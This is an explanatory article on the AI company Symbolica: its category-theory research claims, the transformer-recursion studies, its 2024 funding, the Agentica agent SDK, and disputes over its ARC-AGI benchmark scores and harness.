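Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured how far hundreds of trained image models departed from equivariance when they moved an image very slightly. Convolutional networks have shift equivariance built in and vision transformers do not, but the transformers were often more equivariant after training. This is partly because the built-in equivariance holds only for shifts by whole pixels. Common operations inside the networks distort fine detail, which breaks equivariance for shifts by a fraction of a pixel. Larger and more accurate models also tended to be more equivariant, whatever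 their architecture.

With enough data, a network can learn a symmetry that nobody built into it. This supports Morgan's opponents in the case of images. Gavranović argued that recursion is different, and that built-in structure should therefore be most valuable there.

### Transformers and recursion

In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on two recursive tasks and worked out what the models had learned. The first task was to add 1 to a binary number. The recursive method starts at the right-hand end, turns each 1 into a 0, and stops after turning the first 0 into a 1, so that 1011 becomes 1100. When the digits were in their usual order, the transformer learned a shortcut instead. It found where the digits start to change, copied everything before that point, and wrote a 1 followed by 0s.

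The shortcut works unless every digit is a 1, in which case there is nothing to copy and the answer needs an extra digit. The model failed on all of these numbers, usually by leaving out one zero, as if 111 plus 1 were 100 instead of 1000. Zhang and colleagues could predict up to 91% of the failures from the shortcut they had reconstructed. They reconstructed it by studying an ordinary transformer's attention patterns and altering its inputs, so a useful explanation does not always require a law built into the model.

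The second task was to list the labels in a tree. For a tree with *a* at the top, *c* below it on the left and *t* on the right, one version of the task puts the top label first and gives *a, c, t*. The transformers managed this on unfamiliar trees, since they could read off the labels in the order they appeared in the input. The other version puts the left branch first, then the top, then the right branch, and gives *c, a, t*. The transformers failed completely at this, although they did well when Zhang and colleagues asked for only one step at a time. A follow-up on the same kinds of task, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024), again found that the models learned non-recursive programs, which generalised poorly to deeper recursion.

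In *Limits of Transformer Language Models on Learning to Compose Algorithms* (2024), Thomm, Camposampiero and colleagues studied how much data a transformer needs to learn a task that combines simpler skills. In one task, the model had to follow a trail through a list of words, moving from each word to the one whose first two letters match its last two, and write down the right-hand neighbour of each word on the trail. They trained a transformer with 150 million parameters on this task and its component skills at the same time. It learned all the components perfectly, but it needed about a million examples of the full task, roughly ten times as many as it would have needed to relearn every component from scratch. A model trained on the full task alone did about as well, which suggests that the transformer was not reusing the components.

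Most of this evidence concerns combining skills rather than recursion, but one of the four tasks fits the position paper closely. The model had to find the largest sum from a list without taking two neighbouring numbers. For [3, 1, 4], the answer is 3 + 4 = 7. A program can solve this by going through the list once and remembering two numbers, so the solution is a fold with a two-number state. The transformer again needed more examples than relearning the component skill would have taken.

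Thomm and colleagues also wrote a simple search program for the trail-following task and gave it the component skills as ready-made parts. The program learned the task from a single example. Symbolica hoped for this kind of data efficiency, but the researchers had supplied exactly the right parts, and choosing those parts is the difficult step in a more realistic problem.

These results were good evidence in April 2024, though mainly about fairly small models that had to produce the answer directly. Gavranović was right that nothing in a transformer's architecture makes it learn recursion, but a language model can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue. It then applies the same network repeatedly, much as a recurrent network applies its cell, with the text as its state. Small transformers could already learn single steps of the tree task, so writing out the steps is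 a plausible way round the problem. Errors still accumulate, however. A model that gets each step right 99.9% of the time has about a 37% chance of completing 1,000 steps without a mistake.

A model can also write a recursive program and let a computer run it. GPT-4 and Gemini did this badly when Thomm and colleagues tested them, even with worked examples and several chances to correct their code. By late 2026 their successors were much better. The proof checker Lean defines lists and trees by the same kind of rules as the position paper, and proofs in it routinely use recursion and induction. Models that can write such proofs can express recursive rules correctly. This doesn't show that they could reliably carry out a thousand steps on their own, but that matters less when a computer can do it for them.

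## The public launch of April 2024 and what followed

Symbolica launched publicly on 9 April 2024. It had raised $33 million but did not have a product. Khosla Ventures led the investment, and Day One Ventures, General Catalyst, Abstract Ventures and Buckley Ventures also took part. The company did not disclose its valuation. Goldman counted 16 people at the company, including several mathematicians with doctorates. Others had come from Tesla, the brain-implant company Neuralink and the software company ClearML, according to VentureBeat.

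Goldman reported that Symbolica's Series A (a young company's first large round of investment) was $33 million, while Tong reported $31 million. The difference is the earlier seed money, which VentureBeat and SiliconANGLE's *Beyond Transformers* (2024) both include in the $33 million. Lessard and Gavranović confirmed in their comment on Baez's blog that the seed round was $2 million and the Series A was $31 million. Tong's list of Series A investors leaves out Day One, which may have invested only in the seed round.

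### Khosla's reasons

Khosla had put $50 million into OpenAI in 2019, when it already had a large and proven team. Symbolica had no such record, and Goldman described his investment in the company as a bet on Morgan. "We love people coming from left field," Khosla told her. He still believed in OpenAI, and guessed he had backed 40 to 50 AI companies since 2012. He thought Symbolica had a "reasonably good shot" at finding a more efficient and capable approach.

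An investor with that many companies does not need to think any one of them will probably succeed. If he gave Symbolica a one-in-twenty chance, he would break even on average as long as success multiplied his money by twenty. His decision to invest is therefore weak evidence that the mathematics would work.

He also admitted that he did not understand the position paper and relied on the people who did: "when these really smart people gravitate to an idea, it's an important idea." Symbolica then used his money to hire more such researchers. Another investor applying the same test a few months later would have found the idea more impressive, even if the researchers had discovered nothing new.

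### What Morgan promised

Morgan told Goldman that Symbolica would build "an entire class of models that outperform the transformer". A customer would list the constraints its model had to satisfy, Symbolica would design an architecture to fit them, and the customer would train the model. "We know it's going to work," Morgan told Albergotti. Albergotti noted that selling architectures would be a new kind of business; Google had published the transformer for anyone to use.

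The models would be small and specialised. Morgan thought it made no sense to train one model for everything when a company could train many tiny ones for less money, each far better at its own task than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The small models would need less data and computing power because their structure would be built in from the start. He also told VentureBeat that his approach was a "one-way ticket to interpretability", meaning that people could see what a model had learned, and that this would help regulate AI.

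The first product would be a coding assistant. Morgan told Tong that it would not arrive until early 2025, because the company still had to hire people and train the model. SiliconANGLE also reported plans for a toolkit that others could use to build interpretable models.

The position paper gave some support to the idea of custom architectures, but a network can obey an equation and still learn the wrong rule, so Symbolica could not know in advance that a customer's model would work. Many customers would also have trouble writing their constraints as equations. A bank can write an equation requiring debits and credits to balance, but it has no equation that stops a model from inventing mortgage terms, which is the kind of error Morgan was promising his models would not make.

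Reporters disagreed about whether Symbolica was competing with OpenAI. Tong wrote that it developed foundation models (large general-purpose models that others adapt) to compete with OpenAI, while Albergotti wrote that it was not a direct competitor. Morgan's plans fit both descriptions, because a coding assistant would compete with products built on OpenAI's models, but a business selling architectures mostly would not. The company may not have decided yet which kind of business it wanted to be.

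Some of the coverage also overstated the connection with Google DeepMind. VentureBeat wrote that AI researchers were increasingly validating Symbolica's approach, but its only example was the position paper, which Symbolica staff had co-written. Albergotti had to correct a statement that some of the company's employees had worked at DeepMind. He was more careful about the technology, which he said he had not seen and could not vouch for.

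### Hype, success and safety

Khosla's admission about the paper upset some category theorists. The forum member who feared that hype would leave the field stranded was responding to it, but thought a success might at least persuade policymakers to fund category theory for a while. Gavranović agreed that the concern was justified, but replied that Symbolica's team had the insights behind the theory even though Khosla did not. Another member, Noah Chrein, expected more investors to follow and poach category theorists, writing that $30 million was a "drop in the ocean" by the standards of AI investment.

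Baez was "more worried about what happens if this technology actually works!" He did not explain this in 2024, but in February 2025 he wrote that people were mainly using AI to make the rich and powerful more so. He was happier about Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA, which pays category theorists and others to work on mathematical guarantees of what an AI system will do. When a reader asked him that June which concrete machine learning problems category theory was solving, Baez replied that it was better at abstract problems.

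People who follow AI safety also discussed Symbolica. One would have bet against great commercial success because of Sutton's bitter lesson. Another replied that Sutton recommends learning and search, and that Symbolica's systems would learn, so the lesson does not strictly apply as long as the method can use growing computing power. That condition is demanding, and Symbolica does not appear to have published anything showing that its architecture improves with scale.

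The same discussion raised a more specific doubt about how widely Symbolica's methods would apply. Its chosen fields, writing programs and proving theorems, have exact rules, but structured methods have a poor record on tasks with unclear boundaries, such as deciding whether a blurred photograph shows a cat. Success in those fields would therefore not show that the methods worked elsewhere.

One commenter also said that Symbolica did not present itself as an AI safety project, although models that people could explain and verify would be useful for safety. The commenter worried that the company might make AI more capable without making it correspondingly easier to check.

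### Agentica instead of a coding assistant

Symbolica did not release a coding assistant in early 2025. That July, a profile on Welcome to the Jungle still described a code-generating AI as "set to be released very soon". The posts on Symbolica's blog, which start in December 2025, do not announce one, and the company does not appear to have released the product Morgan described. The staff dispute that Baez reported may have contributed to this, but nobody involved has said so publicly.

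On 9 December 2025 Symbolica announced the Agentica SDK in *Beyond Code Mode* (2025). The SDK is a free, open-source set of tools for building agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps. Many agents use a tool by filling in a fixed form and reading the text that comes back. An Agentica agent instead writes code in a session that stays open, so it can store a result and reuse it many steps later.

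Suppose a programmer gives an agent access to a bank account, asks how much the user has spent this month, and specifies that the answer must be a number. The agent writes code that fetches the payments, selects this month's and adds them up. If the agent returns a sentence, the software rejects it. For a bigger job, the agent can start other agents and pass each of them only the data it needs.

A language model has to write this code, and Symbolica does not supply one. Symbolica's *Introducing Agentica* names GPT-5, Claude 4.5, Gemini Pro and Llama 4, the successors of the models that Morgan had set out to replace. The company's home page, *Intelligence, Redefined*, connects Agentica to Symbolica's mathematics by pointing out that the software uses types and composition, "two of the fundamental building blocks of category theory". But most programming languages have types and let programmers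 combine functions, so the same is true of much ordinary software.

In March 2026 the company opened a test version of an agent builder for people who do not program. Symbolica's *Introducing Agentica* (2026) suggests, among other uses, an agent that watches for designer sample sales in London. The builder can also create entire applications, which makes it the closest thing to the promised coding assistant, though it came about a year late and was built on tools that rely on other companies' models.

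### The ARC-AGI-2 score

Symbolica's best-known results with Agentica come from ARC-AGI, a series of reasoning tests that the AI researcher François Chollet began in 2019. In ARC-AGI-2, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Symbolica's agent, written in 350 lines of Python, had a model write the rule as a program, run it on the examples and correct it. The agent made two attempts at each task and could start up to nine more agents in each.

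Symbolica's *SotA ARC-AGI-2 Results with REPL Agents* (2026) compares three models with and without Agentica on the 120 public tasks.

| Model | Score alone | Score with Agentica | Cost per task alone | Cost per task with Agentica |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28.15% | 49.58% | $1.37 | $10.40 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59.81% (on 107 tasks) | 70.27% | $2.05 | $5.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.03% | 85.28% | $3.81 | $6.94 |

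Agentica helped in every case. It removed about 30% of the failures of both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though the gain was much smaller for Opus 4.6 because it had fewer failures left to fix. Some of the improvement may come from spending more. Symbolica did not test how the models performed alone with the same budget, for example by making extra attempts and choosing the best.

The change of model mattered more than Agentica did. Opus 4.6 alone scored 29 points higher than Opus 4.5 with Agentica, at about a third of the cost. The comparison is slightly uneven because Opus 4.6 was allowed more reasoning, but Anthropic's improvements to its model clearly account for most of the 85.28%.

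The tasks were also public, so the models may have seen them or similar ones in training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, describes evidence of this in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Google's Gemini 3 referred to colours by the numbers that ARC tasks use for them, although the testers had not told it what the numbers meant.

### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grid puzzles with small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and gets no instructions, so it has to discover the controls, the rules and even the goal. The score for each completed level depends on how many actions the player used compared with a typical human tester:

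level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A cap limits the credit for beating the human. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games.

The foundation released the test on 25 March 2026. The same day, Symbolica's *From 0% to 36% on Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported an "unverified" score of 36.08% on the 25 public games, using Agentica with Claude Opus 4.6. The agent completed 113 of 182 levels and seven whole games for $1,005. According to Symbolica, Opus 4.6 without Agentica had scored 0.25% and cost $8,900.

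In *Day 1 of ARC-AGI-3*, a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, the user lairv pointed out that the result did not qualify for the official leaderboard because Symbolica had used a harness, the software and instructions that surround a model. The company had said that its harness was not specific to ARC-AGI. Chollet replied that it was "100% ARC-AGI-3 specific" and told people to read the prompts. A programmer who had worked on early versions of Agentica answered that the SDK was general, but that every application needs instructions for its own tools. He or she found it interesting to see how well an agent could play with a simple set of tools and no solutions.

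Chollet was talking about the instructions and the programmer mainly about the SDK, so both can be right. But Symbolica's headline result compared a model with instructions for this kind of game to one without them, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from Agentica itself.

The foundation worries about tuning to particular games and about tuning to ARC-AGI-3 games in general. Symbolica's scores for individual games offer a rough check on the first. Three games, ft09, vc33 and ls20, had been available before the release, and Symbolica's *Beyond Code Mode* says that its agent solved all the public pre-release games. On release day the agent scored 78%, 17% and 7% on these three. Their average of 34% is slightly below its overall score, so there is no sign that it gained from knowing particular games in advance. The scores cannot rule out the second kind of tuning, which Chollet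 alleged, because all 25 games are ARC-AGI-3 games.

To test how well harnesses carry over to new games, the foundation had hired researchers to build them for the same three early games and then tried them on the rest of the public set. In a variant of the game TR87, one harness raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%, but in BP35 the model scored 0% with or without it. Symbolica's agent was also uneven, scoring 69% on TR87 and 0.2% on BP35. The foundation doesn't count scores on public games as official, because those games are easier than the 110 private ones and anyone can prepare for them.

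### Scores in late 2026

Other developers soon passed 36% on the public games. By the end of July 2026, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, where most scores are self-reported, had an entry at 100% and another at 99.0% that cost $400. Symbolica's result is not on the list.

Scores on the private games are better evidence of progress. In September 2026, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% on 55 of them with the standard setup, which lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. It scored 99.9% with a setup that also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests. In one run with the second setup, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels.

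The difference between 62.7% and 99.9% supports one of the ideas behind Agentica, that a model does much better if it can keep its earlier work. But OpenAI had designed the feature that does this for its own model. The foundation had predicted in March that the best general ideas from outside harnesses would become part of the AI companies' products. When that happens, a company like Symbolica has less to sell.

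Astra also invented a compact notation for the games. One note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", records planned changes to two mechanisms, which Astra identified by their colour numbers. Morgan had argued that models needed rules in their architecture to reason in a structured way. Astra worked out the rules of unfamiliar games and wrote them down in symbols, apparently without the kind of architecture he proposed.

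### Symbolica's own architecture

Symbolica says it is still working on that architecture. As of June 2026, its research page describes a "proprietary non-LLM categorical architecture" for program synthesis. The network would run programs as part of its own computation, use the results to test its plans, and produce provably correct programs. Symbolica acknowledges on the same page that it has "not yet solved" general-purpose program synthesis and that "success is not guaranteed".

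The page recommends Agentica for seeing the company's first steps in this direction. But Agentica runs its programs outside the network, while the research plan depends on running them inside. In August 2026, the home page called for code execution within the architecture and said that "several fundamental breakthroughs" were still necessary.

Further down the home page, Symbolica says in the present tense that its models provide provable guarantees about their behaviour "under all conditions". This is hard to reconcile with the missing breakthroughs unless it describes an aim. The company does not appear to have published test results for any model with its own architecture, or to have named a customer for a custom model. Its later announcements do not seem to mention the text model that did not write from left to right and had helped persuade investors in 2024.
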